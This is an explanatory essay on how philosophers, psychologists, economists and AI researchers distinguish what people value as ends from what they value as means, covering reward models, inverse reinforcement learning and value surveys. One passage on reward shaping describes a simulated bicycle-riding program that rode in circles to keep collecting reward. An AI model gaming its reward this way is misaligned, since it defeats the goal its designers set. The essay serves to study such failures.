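# Empirical methods for telling what people value for its own sake from what they value as a means

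## What it means to want something for its own sake

An end is something a person wants for its own sake, apart from what it leads to, while a means is something they want because of what they expect it to lead to. Philosophers have written about the distinction since Plato and Aristotle. Psychologists and economists ask the narrower question of how to tell a particular person's ends from their means. Their methods include value surveys, questions about trade-offs, experiments that take away a reward, and happiness ratings that people give during the day. The question now matters to AI researchers too, because many AI systems learn what to do from human choices and ratings, and a choice looks the same from outside whether the person is after an end or a means.

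*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, whose AI assistant learns her likes and dislikes by watching what she chooses. She chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables better because she doesn't care for sweet food, or she may hate the taste of vegetables but eat them because she thinks they will keep her healthy. The best way to help her depends on which is true. In the first case, she would be glad if the assistant cooked vegetables more often, while in the second, she would do better with a healthier ice cream.

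### Ends, means and things that are both

The two versions of Alice differ partly in whether their choice depends on a belief. *Intrinsic values*, a philosophy tutorial from the University of Hong Kong, defines desiring something as a means as desiring it because you believe it will promote another of your ends. You desire it as an end in itself if you would desire it regardless of any such belief. The belief can be false. If vegetables did nothing for health, the health-minded Alice would still want them as a means, even though they wouldn't work, and an assistant could help her by telling her so. That information would make no difference to an Alice who simply likes the taste.

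People often want something both for its own sake and as a means. The entry on desire in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a father who wants his child to do well for the child's own sake, and also because he would lose sleep if the child were doing badly. On this account, to desire something intrinsically is to desire it at least partly for itself. Health and friendship are also wanted in both ways. Both are on the philosopher William Frankena's list of intrinsic goods, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) reproduces, and both are useful, since healthy people can work and friends help with practical tasks. Money is not on Frankena's list, and the Hong Kong tutorial treats it as a plain case of a means because it has no value once it can't buy anything, though people can come to want even money for itself.

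A method that classifies each thing as either an end or a means will misdescribe much of what people care about. It makes more sense to ask how much people would still want something without its consequences. The answer may also change with the situation. The pragmatist philosopher John Dewey argued that an end in one context is a means in another, and that looking for a timeless list of ends is therefore a mistake.

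Means normally cause their ends, but some things people want for the sake of an end are instances or parts of it. Suppose a drunken reveller wakes someone at night, and the sleeper decides not to yell at him. If the sleeper holds back to avoid having rocks thrown at the window, his restraint is a means. If he holds back because he wants to be civil and tolerant, his restraint is itself a piece of civil behaviour rather than a cause of it. Philosophers call the wish to hold back in the second case a realizer desire. No experiment can remove the civility and leave the restraint as it was, so a method that relies on separating causes from effects doesn't work here.

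The same point helps with a puzzle about the Alice who likes vegetables. A psychological hedonist, who thinks people want only pleasure for its own sake, could call even her dinner a means to the pleasure of eating it. It seems more natural to treat the enjoyment as part of the meal she wants than as a separate result of it. Marklund and colleagues do count her eating as an end.

### What people value and what is valuable

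In *Two distinctions in goodness*, first published in 1983, Korsgaard (1996) argued that philosophers had treated two distinctions as one. The distinction between ends and means concerns how people value things. The distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic goodness concerns whether a thing has its goodness in itself or gets it from another source. A person can therefore value something as an end even though any goodness it has comes from elsewhere.

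*Objective and Unconditioned Value* (Langton 2007) gives cases where the way people value a thing doesn't match the value it has. A miser values money for its own sake, though money is worth having only for what it does. A child loves a tattered teddy bear that has no value at all. Penicillin was useful for millennia before anyone knew enough to want it. Psychologists and economists can find out that the miser wants money as an end, but surveys and laboratory experiments will not settle whether he is foolish to do so, which is a question for ethics.

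Langton also thought Korsgaard's list of ways to value things was too short. Her example is Rudolph, who values his wedding ring because of its association with his marriage. He doesn't value the ring purely for itself, but he doesn't value it for its effects either, so it is neither an end nor a means.

### The removal test

Most of the empirical methods test, explicitly or implicitly, whether a person still wants something once they no longer expect it to have a particular consequence, with all else held fixed. If Alice stops choosing vegetables once she learns that they do nothing for her health, she wanted them as a means. If she keeps choosing them, she may want them as an end.

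Philosophers have long run versions of this test in conversation and in imagination. One version is to keep asking "why is that good?" Someone might say that helping people in need is good because it satisfies their needs, and that satisfying their needs is good because it pleases them. Eventually the answer is that it just is good. In 1903, G. E. Moore proposed a more drastic version, which is to imagine a thing existing in complete isolation and ask whether its existence would still be good. Moore was asking what is good rather than what people want, but the method is the same.

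In Korsgaard's best-known example, people who want a mink coat would not exchange it for a plastic parka, even if the parka kept the cold out better. So they don't want the coat only for warmth. In *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, Tucker argues that the coat could not have value as an end, because whatever value it has still depends on the value of other things, including its usefulness against the cold. His argument is about the coat's value, but a similar worry applies to why people want it. Their refusal to swap doesn't show whether they also want the coat for its own sake or for some other benefit, such as their neighbours' envy.

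A story in the Hong Kong tutorial shows the same problem. John wants to visit Mary because he hopes to borrow her car and play with her dog, whose company is one of the few things he wants for their own sake. He doesn't know that the car is at the garage. If somebody told him, he would still want to go because of the dog, and a researcher who stopped there might wrongly conclude that he values visiting Mary for its own sake. But the dog died last week, and without the dog or the car, the story gives him no reason to visit. A researcher has to remove every consequence that matters to the person, including ones nobody thought to ask about, before a remaining desire is good evidence that the person values something for its own sake. Even then, Rudolph's ring would pass the test, because he never wanted it for its effects.

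Asking people to imagine an activity without its benefit raises a different problem. In *The structure of intrinsic motivation*, Fishbach and Woolley review research on means-ends fusion, in which a person no longer perceives an activity and its goal as separate. People asked why they take a stroll in the park may find the question strange, because they take a stroll in order to take a stroll. Fishbach and Woolley regard this inseparability as the mark of wanting an activity as an end, and they think it comes in degrees. But repeatedly pairing an activity with a reward can also produce it. Their examples include a pigeon that becomes visibly excited while pecking for food, and patients addicted to opioids who can no longer separate the medicine from feeling well. Someone who can't imagine the activity without the benefit can't reliably say whether they would still want it if the benefit were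 gone.

Watching behaviour avoids the need for imagination, but habit can be mistaken for valuing something for its own sake. A retired baker may keep getting up at four for months with no bread to bake and no love of the early morning. Means do seem to turn into ends, but persistence alone doesn't establish that this has happened, because habits can outlast their reasons.

Holding all else fixed is also hard. A study with children aged three to five suggests that telling people about a consequence can change how they feel about the thing itself. The children ate less of a food, carrots or crackers, after hearing that it would help them to read or count. In another study that Fishbach and Woolley describe, a cafeteria label reading "Healthy Choice Turnips" reduced consumption by almost 30 percent compared with one that advertised a herb, honey and balsamic glaze. That result is harder to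 interpret, because the labels also differed in how tasty they made the food sound. The study with children is closer to a clean test, and it suggests that researchers may struggle to add or remove a benefit without also changing how much people like the thing.

The test can also make an end look like a means, because valuing something for its own sake can still depend on a belief about it. A man may love a friend for her own sake and stop loving her when he learns that she has lied to him for years. His love depended on believing she was honest, but he wasn't using the friendship to obtain honesty.

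### Three meanings of "intrinsic"

Philosophers call a desire intrinsic when the person wants the thing for itself. The object can be nearly anything. People want their children to flourish, their team to win and injustice to end, and they may want these things without expecting to enjoy them or even to be alive when they happen.

In self-determination theory, a theory of motivation associated with the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, intrinsic motivation is narrower and applies to activities. According to *Intrinsic Motivation*, an overview on the theory's website, the main reward of an intrinsically motivated activity is the interest or enjoyment of doing it. Motivation is extrinsic when people act for a separable consequence, even an internal one such as feeling proud of having finished or avoiding shame. A parent who sits up all night with a sick child probably doesn't enjoy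 it, so the sitting up is not intrinsically motivated in this sense, although the parent wants the child's recovery for its own sake. Researchers who measure how much people enjoy a task have therefore not measured what people value for its own sake, even if they report it as what people "intrinsically value".

Psychologists also use "intrinsic" in relation to psychological needs. Deci and Ryan (2000) trace this use to a problem with older theories, which explained behaviour by bodily drives such as hunger. Curious exploration and vigorous play had no apparent tie to any drive. Attempts to explain them led to the idea of intrinsic motivation and eventually to a set of psychological needs: autonomy (acting by one's own choice), competence and relatedness (connection with others). Self-determination theorists also use the term "intrinsic aspirations" for life goals that satisfy these needs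 directly, such as personal growth.

That classification sorts goals by their content, but the content doesn't show why a given person holds a goal. An intrinsic aspiration may or may not be an end for the person who has it. Fishbach and Woolley describe an employee who signs up for a long and difficult training programme to qualify for a promotion. Learning new skills sounds like personal growth, but this employee wants the programme as a means. They contrast this employee with one so immersed in pursuing a bonus that the work feels like an end in itself, although psychologists usually classify money as an extrinsic goal.

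### Rewards, values and reward models

AI researchers have their own terms for much of this, and they use "value" in a specific sense. A reward function gives each state or action a number meant to express what is wanted at that moment. A value function gives the total future reward expected from a state. A state that carries no reward can therefore have high value if it is likely to lead to states that do.

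Suppose that for the Alice who dislikes vegetables, eating them tonight is worth −1 and eating ice cream would be worth +2. She expects the vegetables to lead to good health worth +10 later, and the ice cream to poorer health worth +3. For dinner alone, her reward function gives ice cream 3 points more than vegetables. Value also counts everything that follows, so the vegetables have a value of −1 + 10 = 9 and the ice cream has a value of 2 + 3 = 5. Alice looks ahead, so she chooses by value and eats the vegetables. (When the future has no end date, Marklund and colleagues count each reward relative to the long-run average.) If Alice changed her mind about nutrition, the values would change but the rewards for dinner would not.

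An assistant observes only Alice's choices, not these numbers. A reward model is a reward function that a computer learns from human comparisons or ratings and that developers then use to train an AI system. In the common method that Marklund and colleagues analyse, the program assumes that the probability of choosing one option over another is given by the logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), where x is the difference in their rewards. A difference of zero gives even odds, and a large positive difference makes the choice nearly certain. Suppose Alice's choices follow this formula, but with value in place of reward. She then picks vegetables with probability σ(9 − 5), or about 98 percent. The program infers from these choices that vegetables are 4 points more rewarding than ice cream, when for Alice they are 3 points less rewarding. Observing more dinners of the same kind increases the program's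 certainty in this estimate without correcting it.

Marklund and colleagues call this error conflation, and they prove that in one simple environment even a slight amount of it leads to the worst possible behaviour. The people who supply data for a chatbot's reward model typically compare written answers, and they too may prefer an answer for itself or for what they think it will lead to. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) gives the example of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI language model trained on such judgments. Its annotators considered whether answers were helpful, honest and harmless, but training combined their feedback into a single reward signal that did not distinguish deep moral commitments from passing preferences.

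## Why choices alone do not show what people ultimately want

Alice's assistant had only her choices to go on, and many economists have deliberately accepted the same restriction. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed a theory of consumer demand that used only what people buy at given prices and incomes, without referring to mental satisfaction. His main condition is that choices be consistent. If Alice buys a basket of vegetables when she could have afforded a basket of ice cream, she should not buy the ice cream on another day when she could still afford the vegetables. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker showed that a somewhat stronger condition lets an economist treat a shopper as if she ranked every possible basket and bought the best one within her budget. Economists call a ranking inferred this way a revealed preference.

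The ranking of baskets doesn't show the reasons behind it. The Alice who likes vegetables and the Alice who eats them for her health can both satisfy Samuelson's condition and have exactly the same ranking. An economist forecasting how much broccoli a town will buy after a small price rise may not care which of them lives there. But the difference matters once something changes the connection between the goods and what people want them for.

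### Goods as inputs

The economist Kelvin Lancaster argued in *A New Approach to Consumer Theory* (1966) that people want the characteristics of goods rather than the goods themselves. A meal provides nutrition and flavour, and a dinner party adds company. Different goods supply these characteristics in different proportions, so purchases can give some evidence of which ones a person wants. If Alice switches from carrots to vitamin pills as soon as the pills become the cheaper source of vitamins, she was probably buying carrots for their vitamins rather than their texture. But the researcher has to decide which characteristics to list, and a listed characteristic may itself be a means, as vitamins are to health.

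George Stigler and Gary Becker's *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977) builds on Becker's earlier theory of household production, in which households combine market goods with time and skill to produce what their members want, such as health or the enjoyment of music. On this view, someone who listens to more music every year has not changed her tastes. Practice has made her better at getting enjoyment out of each hour, so she listens more. Stigler and Becker assumed that underlying tastes stay stable over time and differ little between people, and they explained differences in behaviour by prices, incomes and skills. The theory therefore assumes what people ultimately want instead of inferring it from their choices, and the woman's listening record would look the same if she had come to love music more.

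Robert Pollak and Michael Wachter objected in 1975 that people may like or dislike the time they put into household production. An hour of cooking produces a dinner, and the cook may also enjoy the work. Her grocery bills don't show how much of the hour she spends for the sake of the dinner and how much because she enjoys cooking.

### Beliefs and preferences

Charles Manski pointed out in *Measuring Expectations* (2004) that people choose according to both what they want and what they expect, so the same choice fits many combinations of preferences and beliefs. Economists usually deal with this by assuming that people's expectations are correct, which they call rational expectations. Manski argued that they often had little evidence for this assumption.

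Alice's behavior is consistent with many combinations of tastes and beliefs. She acts as though vegetables were worth 4 points more than ice cream. That gap is the difference in taste, plus the probability she gives to vegetables being good for her multiplied by how much she values the health benefit. In the original example, she dislikes vegetables by 3 points, is certain of the benefit and values it at 7, so the gap is −3 + 1 × 7 = 4. It would also be 4 if she were only half sure but valued the benefit twice as much (−3 + 0.5 × 14), or if she thought diet made no difference to her health and preferred the taste of vegetables by 4 points. Even an observer who knew the gap exactly could not work out her taste, her belief and the value she places on health, because there would be one equation with three unknowns.

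### The worker and her holiday

Even when we know a person's beliefs, her choices may not show what she values for its own sake. Suppose a worker earns money, always spends it on a holiday, and everyone, including her, knows this. Under reward function A, money is worth 0 to her and the holiday is worth 10, so money is purely a means. Under reward function B, money is worth 6 and the holiday 4, so she wants both for their own sake. Either way, working brings her 10 points, ignoring any discount for having to wait. An observer could not find out which reward function she has by making home more or less attractive, because under both she works as long as staying home is worth less than 10 and stays there once it is worth more.

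Then she can no longer buy holidays with the money, perhaps because the borders close. Under A, work now leads to nothing she wants, so she should stop and take her 3 points at home. Under B, she still gets 6 points from the money and should keep working. An assistant that had learned B when A was true would go on finding her overtime, which is another case of conflation.

The example depends on the fixed link between money and the holiday. If the worker, once paid, could sometimes take a sofa worth 7 points instead of the holiday, she would refuse the sofa under A and accept it under B. Choices can therefore distinguish a means from an end when the person can actually get one without the other.

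### Inverse reinforcement learning

In AI research, inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function from behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function and a program searches for a good policy, which is a rule for what to do in each state. The inverse problem starts with the policy. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterises all the reward functions for which an observed policy is optimal. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) restates the condition as a set of inequalities. In every state, following the policy must bring at least as much expected reward as taking any other action once and then returning to the policy. Many reward functions usually meet this condition. A reward of zero everywhere always does, because every policy then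 earns the same reward.

Real people do not pick the best option every time, and, as with Alice's dinners, how consistently they choose indicates how large the gap between the options is. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out how far this helps when choices follow the logistic formula. They assumed that the observer knows every choice probability perfectly, knows how actions lead from one state to another, and knows how noisy the choices are. Even then, the observer can pick any value function v whatsoever and find exactly one reward function f to go with it:

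f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

Here π(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in state s, λ measures the noise, E[v(s′)] is the average value of the next state, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Counting the unknowns leads to the same conclusion. With five states and three actions in each, there are fifteen rewards to find. The three probabilities in each state must add up to one, so behaviour provides only ten independent numbers, which leaves five unknowns free, one for each state.

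Cao and colleagues conclude that the basic difficulty of inverse reinforcement learning is separating immediate rewards from future ones, which is the mathematical form of the problem of telling ends from means. The simplest way to separate them is to set v to zero everywhere. The reward is then λ log π(a|s), as though the person wanted each thing she chose for its own sake and never looked ahead. For Alice, this reproduces the assistant's mistaken figure of 4 points in favour of vegetables. Cao and colleagues point out that many inverse reinforcement learning methods tacitly assume that v is zero.

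### Rewarding a means without doing harm

Programmers sometimes reward a means on purpose. A program that receives reward only at the very end of a long task learns slowly, so they add reward for progress along the way, a technique called shaping. It can go wrong. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal and rewarded it for heading in the right direction. It learned to ride in circles, collecting the reward again on each lap. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of shaping to extra rewards that lack a particular form. The safe form for a move from state s to state s′ is

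F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ, the potential, can be any function that assigns a number to each state. The program receives credit for reaching a state with a high potential and loses it again on leaving. Over a whole sequence of moves the terms cancel in pairs until only the potential of the starting state is left, and no later choice can affect that.

For someone who gets the money and then goes on holiday, reward B gives the same points as reward A with a potential of 6 on the money state and 0 everywhere else. With γ equal to 1, the potential adds 6 − 0 = 6 points for getting the money and 0 − 6 = −6 points for going on holiday, which reduces the holiday from 10 points to 4. But the potential also subtracts 6 points for leaving the money state for anywhere else, and B has no such rule, so the two rewards differ when the borders close.

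| | Reward A | Reward B | A with the potential added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money leads to a holiday | 0 + 10 = 10 | 6 + 4 = 10 | 6 − 6 + 10 = 10 |
| Money leads to nothing | 0 | 6 | 6 − 6 = 0 |
| Staying at home | 3 | 3 | 3 |

For B to be harmless under any change in the world, the worker would have to lose the 6 points whenever she left the money state, wherever she went next. If she lost only 4, fruitless work would still bring her 2 points, and she would choose it over an hour at home worth 1. The same argument applies to any remainder, however small. Ng and colleagues proved more generally that, apart from rescaling all rewards by a positive number, any change to the reward function that lacks the potential form can lead to worse behaviour in some environment.

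The bonus also cancels out if the worker keeps the money forever. If γ is 0.9, getting the money brings 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 points, and the worker loses 6 − 5.4 = 0.6 points in each later period in the money state. Discounted and added up over an unlimited future, these losses total exactly 5.4. If the sequence can end, the potential has to be zero in the final state, or the worker would keep the bonus.

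Reward functions learned from behaviour often incorporate the consequences that actions had when the behaviour was observed. Rawat and Rust (2026) explain how this happens in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of inverse reinforcement learning and its counterpart in economics, in which researchers estimate preferences from sequences of choices. A learned reward can include a shaping term, which changes the reward without changing which behaviour is best. When the reward depends only on the current state and action, this term contains an average over what used to happen next. Such a reward fits the old behaviour perfectly, but it can predict the wrong behaviour when the same actions lead to different results.

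### What unlimited data leave open

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call a reward function partially identifiable when several candidates fit the data equally well and no amount of further data of the same kind would separate them. They worked out how much ambiguity remains for many kinds of data, including comparisons between pieces of behaviour. When people's choices follow a logistic noise model, the data cannot detect two kinds of change to the reward function. One is potential-based shaping. The other is moving reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average the same. For example, a job might pay a bonus half the time. A worker might get 10 points of reward with a bonus and 0 without one, or 5 points either way because she doesn't care about bonuses. Both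 average 5, so she would behave the same. If the employer made the bonus certain, the job would be worth 10 to her under the first reward function and 5 under the second.

Whether this ambiguity matters depends on what the learned reward function is for. If a program will act in the environment the data came from, most of the reward functions that fit the data lead to equally good behaviour. For example, Rawat and Rust report that Google Maps engineers estimated a model of drivers' route preferences from 110 million trips, and that its recommendations were 16 to 24 percent better. A planner can suggest good routes even if its model does not show whether people take the coast road for the view or because it tends to be quiet.

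The guarantees can disappear entirely when the environment changes. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever an action now has different results, the reward learned for it could be almost anything and still fit all the old data. This result relies on rewards that depend on the next state. A reward that depends only on the current state and action avoids this problem, but the ambiguity that Cao and colleagues found remains.

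### When people make mistakes

All these results assume that the observer knows how people turn what they want into what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which is the procedure, sensible or not, that turns the reward function into behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is some planner that produces that behaviour from that reward function.

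The worker may be a sensible person who wants a holiday. She may want nothing and work by fixed routine. She may never look ahead, and want to do each thing only at the moment she does it. Or she may hate holidays and reliably choose the worst option. All four descriptions predict her behaviour perfectly, and watching her in more environments need not rule any of them out, because we can assume whatever planner fits her behaviour, however strange.

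The strange descriptions are at least as simple as the first one by Armstrong and Mindermann's measure, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Simplicity measured this way therefore gives no reason to prefer the first. A planner that ignores rewards needs little more than a record of the behaviour. Reversing both the reward and the planner, so that the person wants the opposite and always acts against what she wants, adds almost nothing to the length. A realistic description is probably longer, because it has to say how strongly each human bias operates. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The claim that realistic descriptions are long rests on informal arguments like this one,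 not a proof.

People nevertheless judge each other's aims and mistakes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions" that they could not have learned from observation alone. Some of these are easy to accept, such as the assumption that people do not systematically pursue what they hate. Telling means from ends requires a more contestable assumption about how far ahead a person looks. The worker who never thinks about her holiday is a realistic example, since plenty of people do parts of their jobs because they enjoy them or have got used to them.

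### Data that narrow the answer

If researchers assume that people choose reasonably well, they can narrow down what a person wants by watching that person under different conditions. Amin and Singh give the example of an animal in a maze that always takes the shortest route to a spot x. Some of its routes pass through another spot, y, and researchers can't tell from this maze whether the animal likes y or is just passing through. A second maze with different walls can show that it does like y. In a third, the animal goes to y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11, which gives some idea of how much it likes each.

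An experimenter who could rearrange the world at will would need few experiments. Amin and Singh's method first finds the best and worst places by offering choices between pairs. For every other place, it then offers a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and the worst, and adjusts the odds until the two are about equally attractive. The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of places. Amin and Singh also tried methods that used a single maze, which did worse. In simulated mazes of 100 squares, where the best square was worth 10 points, even the best of these methods had a worst error that averaged more than 5 points.

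Cao and colleagues showed that two environments are typically enough to recover the whole reward function, up to adding a constant, if the person wants the same things in both and the environments differ in the right way. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates this requirement in terms of potentials. Two environments are not enough if shaping the true reward function with one potential in the first, and with another in the second, produces the same false reward function. Giving the worker a longer commute would change the environment but would not help, because money would still always lead to a holiday. The change has to affect that link, as it does in experiments that take a reward away. The environments should also differ a good deal, since small errors in estimating people's choices can otherwise produce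 large errors in the reward.

Differences in patience can also distinguish A from B. Suppose the holiday comes some time after the money, and a very impatient worker gives it only a fifth of its full value. Under A, work is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2 points to her, so she stays at home, which is worth 3. Under B, work is worth 6 + 0.2 × 4 = 6.8, so she goes to work. This comparison assumes that impatient and patient people want the same things, and they may not.

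Observing people in different groups can also help show what they value for its own sake. Someone who helps a colleague may care about the colleague or may enjoy the task. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, model each person's total reward as their own reward plus a weighted share of other people's. They prove that observing a single group is not enough to determine each person's own rewards, even if the observer knows the weights. Observing everyone in two sufficiently different groups can determine those rewards up to a constant. They assume that people know what the others want and care equally about whomever they are with, which seems more plausible for a stable team than for a family and a group of strangers.

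When researchers cannot change the conditions, they often assume that they know the reward for one option in every state. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study by Lee, Sudhir and Wang of people who pay to read fiction in instalments. Readers may sit through a weak chapter because they want to know what happens next, so reading it is partly a means. Lee, Sudhir and Wang assumed that giving up the story is worth zero, which let them separate the appeal of a chapter from the appeal of continuing. Rawat and Rust warn that if such an assumption is wrong, the model can fit the observed behaviour perfectly and still get the rewards wrong. This method would not help with the worker. Once she has money she can only go on holiday, so assuming the reward for that option would mean assuming what the researchers want to find out.

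Such models do sometimes pass the hard test of predicting how people will respond to a change. Rawat and Rust cite Todd and Wolpin (2006), who estimated a model from the control group in a field experiment and accurately predicted how the treated group would change its behaviour. This success supports a model's assumptions more strongly for changes like the one tested than for other changes.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers people who are still finding out what they like, such as someone who tries many film genres before settling on thrillers. If an observer knows only that the viewer's choices become nearly as good as possible on average, the observer can work out her favourite genre, but no method can guarantee to recover how much she likes the others. The observer can learn more if the viewer keeps choosing with logistic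 noise while forming an increasingly accurate idea of what each genre is worth. How often she picks each genre then shows roughly how much she likes it. For tasks with several steps, however, Abdel Sadek and colleagues recover the total reward that an action is expected to lead to. For the worker's decision to go to work, that total is 10 under both A and B.

Manski proposed asking people to state their expectations as probabilities and combining the answers with their choices. If Alice says that vegetables do nothing for her health, her choice must come from something else, such as taste. The worker's case is harder because both reward functions fit the same belief, but a survey could find other workers who doubt that their money will ever buy a holiday. If they work just as hard for the same pay, A becomes less likely. People act on what they believe about the world, so a difference in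 beliefs can serve as a second environment.

When researchers know what people want, they can also use choices to infer what people believe. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players by Anderson and colleagues (2025), who assumed that a server wants to win the game and used the players' serves to infer what they believed about their chances. The players served less well than they could have, which Anderson and colleagues attributed to mistaken beliefs. In most of life, unlike in tennis, researchers cannot specify in advance what people want. Rawat and Rust note that relatively little work has been done on telling whether people choose badly because they are poor at working out what to do or because they have mistaken beliefs.

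## Asking people which things they value for themselves

A researcher could ask the worker who always spends her pay on a holiday whether she would still want the money if it could buy nothing. Asking is easy, and a question can cover situations that never come up in her life. But she has to understand the question, know the answer and be willing to give it. Psychologists and market researchers have developed several ways to ask people what they value, and only some include asking why.

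### Questionnaires about values

In 1973 the social psychologist Milton Rokeach published a Value Survey. According to the encyclopedia entry *Values Theory and Research*, respondents rank 18 "terminal" values, which are desired end states such as freedom, equality and salvation, and separately rank 18 "instrumental" values, which are ways of behaving such as politeness, honesty and obedience. Rokeach decided in advance which list each value belonged on, so the lists don't show whether a respondent values something for its own sake or as a means. A woman who ranks honesty first may care about being honest regardless of the consequences, and a man who ranks freedom highly may want it mainly so that he can run his business as he likes.

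In 1992, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz tested whether the division shows up in people's answers. *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?* (Schwartz, 1994) reported results from 25,863 people in 44 countries, most of them schoolteachers or university students. They rated 56 values as guiding principles in their lives, from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance). Schwartz kept terminal values, phrased as nouns, and instrumental values, phrased as adjectives, in separate lists. He then drew maps that placed two values close together if people who rated one highly also tended to rate the other highly. If the division mattered to respondents, the two lists should have filled different parts of the map. Instead, values clustered by the kind of goal they express, such as security, pleasure or the welfare of friends, whichever list they came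 from.

Schwartz and Wolfgang Bilsky had found the opposite in *Toward a Theory of the Universal Content and Structure of Values* (1990), where the division distinguished values in every sample. Schwartz later suspected that such results came from people using the rating scale differently on two separate lists. In the newer survey, respondents began each list by choosing and rating their most and least important values, which made their use of the scale more consistent. He also cited a 1989 study by Weishut, in which 166 Israeli teachers rated 16 values phrased both ways, for example as "ambitious" and as "ambition", and gave virtually the same ratings. Schwartz dropped the distinction and defined values simply as goals.

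His evidence counts against Rokeach's two lists, but it is little help in deciding whether people value some things as ends and others as means. Changing "ambitious" to "ambition" does not change why someone wants to be ambitious. The maps wouldn't separate ends from means either. A person who wants health for its own sake and exercise for the sake of health will probably rate both highly, so the two will tend to sit close together. The worker would rate wealth as important whether she wants money for itself or only for the holiday.

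Steven Reiss, a psychologist at Ohio State University, tried to list only things people value for their own sake. He and Susan Havercamp asked people to rate several hundred statements about their goals and applied factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of answers that rise and fall together. They reported 15 groups in 1998, and Reiss later settled on 16 basic desires: power, independence, curiosity, acceptance, order, saving, honour, idealism, social contact, family, status, vengeance, romance, eating, physical activity and tranquillity. He believed that people feel pleasure when they get something they already wanted, and that they don't pursue these things for the pleasure.

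Factor analysis can show that a wish for revenge differs from a wish for status, because some people score high on one and low on the other, but it can't show that anyone wants status for its own sake. Reiss's claim that people want such things for their own sake came from his choice of statements and his interpretation of them, and some items on his list, such as saving, look like means for at least some people.

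### Laddering

Market researchers ask people why they prefer one product to another. In 1982 Jonathan Gutman proposed that shoppers connect a product's attributes with consequences for themselves, and those consequences with personal values, so that the product is a means and the value is the end. *Laddering Theory, Method, Analysis, and Interpretation* (Reynolds and Gutman, 1988) describes an interview for tracing these connections. The interviewer might show the respondent the names of three brands and ask how two of them are alike and different from the third. Once she has named a difference and said which side of it she prefers, the interviewer asks, "Why is that important to you?" and then repeats the question for each answer she gives. One woman in a study of salty snacks liked flavoured crisps for their strong taste, which meant that she ate less. Eating less kept her from getting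 fat, which gave her a better figure, and the better figure gave her self-esteem.

Suppose an interviewer asks a man why he cycles to work, and the questioning produces this ladder:

cycling to work → keeping fit → having energy in the evening → playing with his children → "Family is everything"

The transcript would look the same in three different cases. The last answer may be an end, if he wants the time with his children whatever else comes of it and would find it odd to be asked for a further reason. But people also say "family is everything" when they are expected to say something deep, and he might say it even if he mostly cycled to avoid the bus. Or he may be tired. Reynolds and Gutman put a typical session at 60 to 75 minutes, and QRCA Views' *Dolphins, Volcanoes, and Insights* (2025), an article for professional interviewers, warns that answers can become less accurate as an interview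 goes on because people are frustrated, unsure or fatigued.

A ladder includes only one reason at each step, and people often have several, so an interviewer could learn more by going back down it. The interviewer could ask whether the cyclist would still cycle if a gym near his office kept him just as fit, and whether he would still want the energy if his children were away for the summer. If he says he would still cycle, he has some reason for cycling that the ladder left out.

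Interviewers can also keep asking after someone has named an end. One man said he wanted a satisfying drink after work because he just enjoyed it. Reynolds and Gutman present this answer as a block to get around, and the interviewer asked what he would drink if he had no wine cooler (a mix of wine and fruit juice). He said a light beer, but he found it hard to stop once he started on beer, and then he would fall asleep before he could talk to his wife. Their ladder for him ends in "good family life", which explains why he prefers wine coolers to beer but not why he wants a satisfying drink. His first answer to that question may have been complete.

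Another respondent also said he just liked wine coolers. When the interviewer asked why his friends served them at parties, he guessed that they wanted to impress people, probably for the sake of their self-esteem. Asking about other people is a standard way to get around embarrassment. The answer may well describe the respondent too, but it may only be a guess about his friends.

To combine many interviews, Reynolds and Gutman count how often one element leads to another and map the links that enough people mention, usually at least three to five in a sample of 50 or 60. A chain can appear on the map even if no respondent gave the whole chain. The map is good enough for planning an advertisement, but an assistant that used it to describe Alice could credit her with a chain of reasons that nobody has.

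### Asking people to imagine getting nothing else

Spencer Greenberg, the founder of the website Clearer Thinking, put the removal test into a questionnaire. Clearer Thinking's *Which intrinsic values set different demographic groups apart?* (2018) describes the study, in which he gave people 60 statements, such as "That I myself feel happy". For each one, they said whether they didn't value it, valued it but not intrinsically, or valued it intrinsically, meaning they would still value it even if they got no other benefit from it.

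Many people found the idea of intrinsic value hard. Greenberg gave them a short introduction and a quiz, and he kept only those who got at least two of three questions right and could give a suitable definition of it. This removed about 30 percent of the data and left 215 people. They came from the online labour market Mechanical Turk, his own Facebook page and a Facebook group for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Only 68 said they were not effective altruists at all, so the overall figures describe an unusual group.

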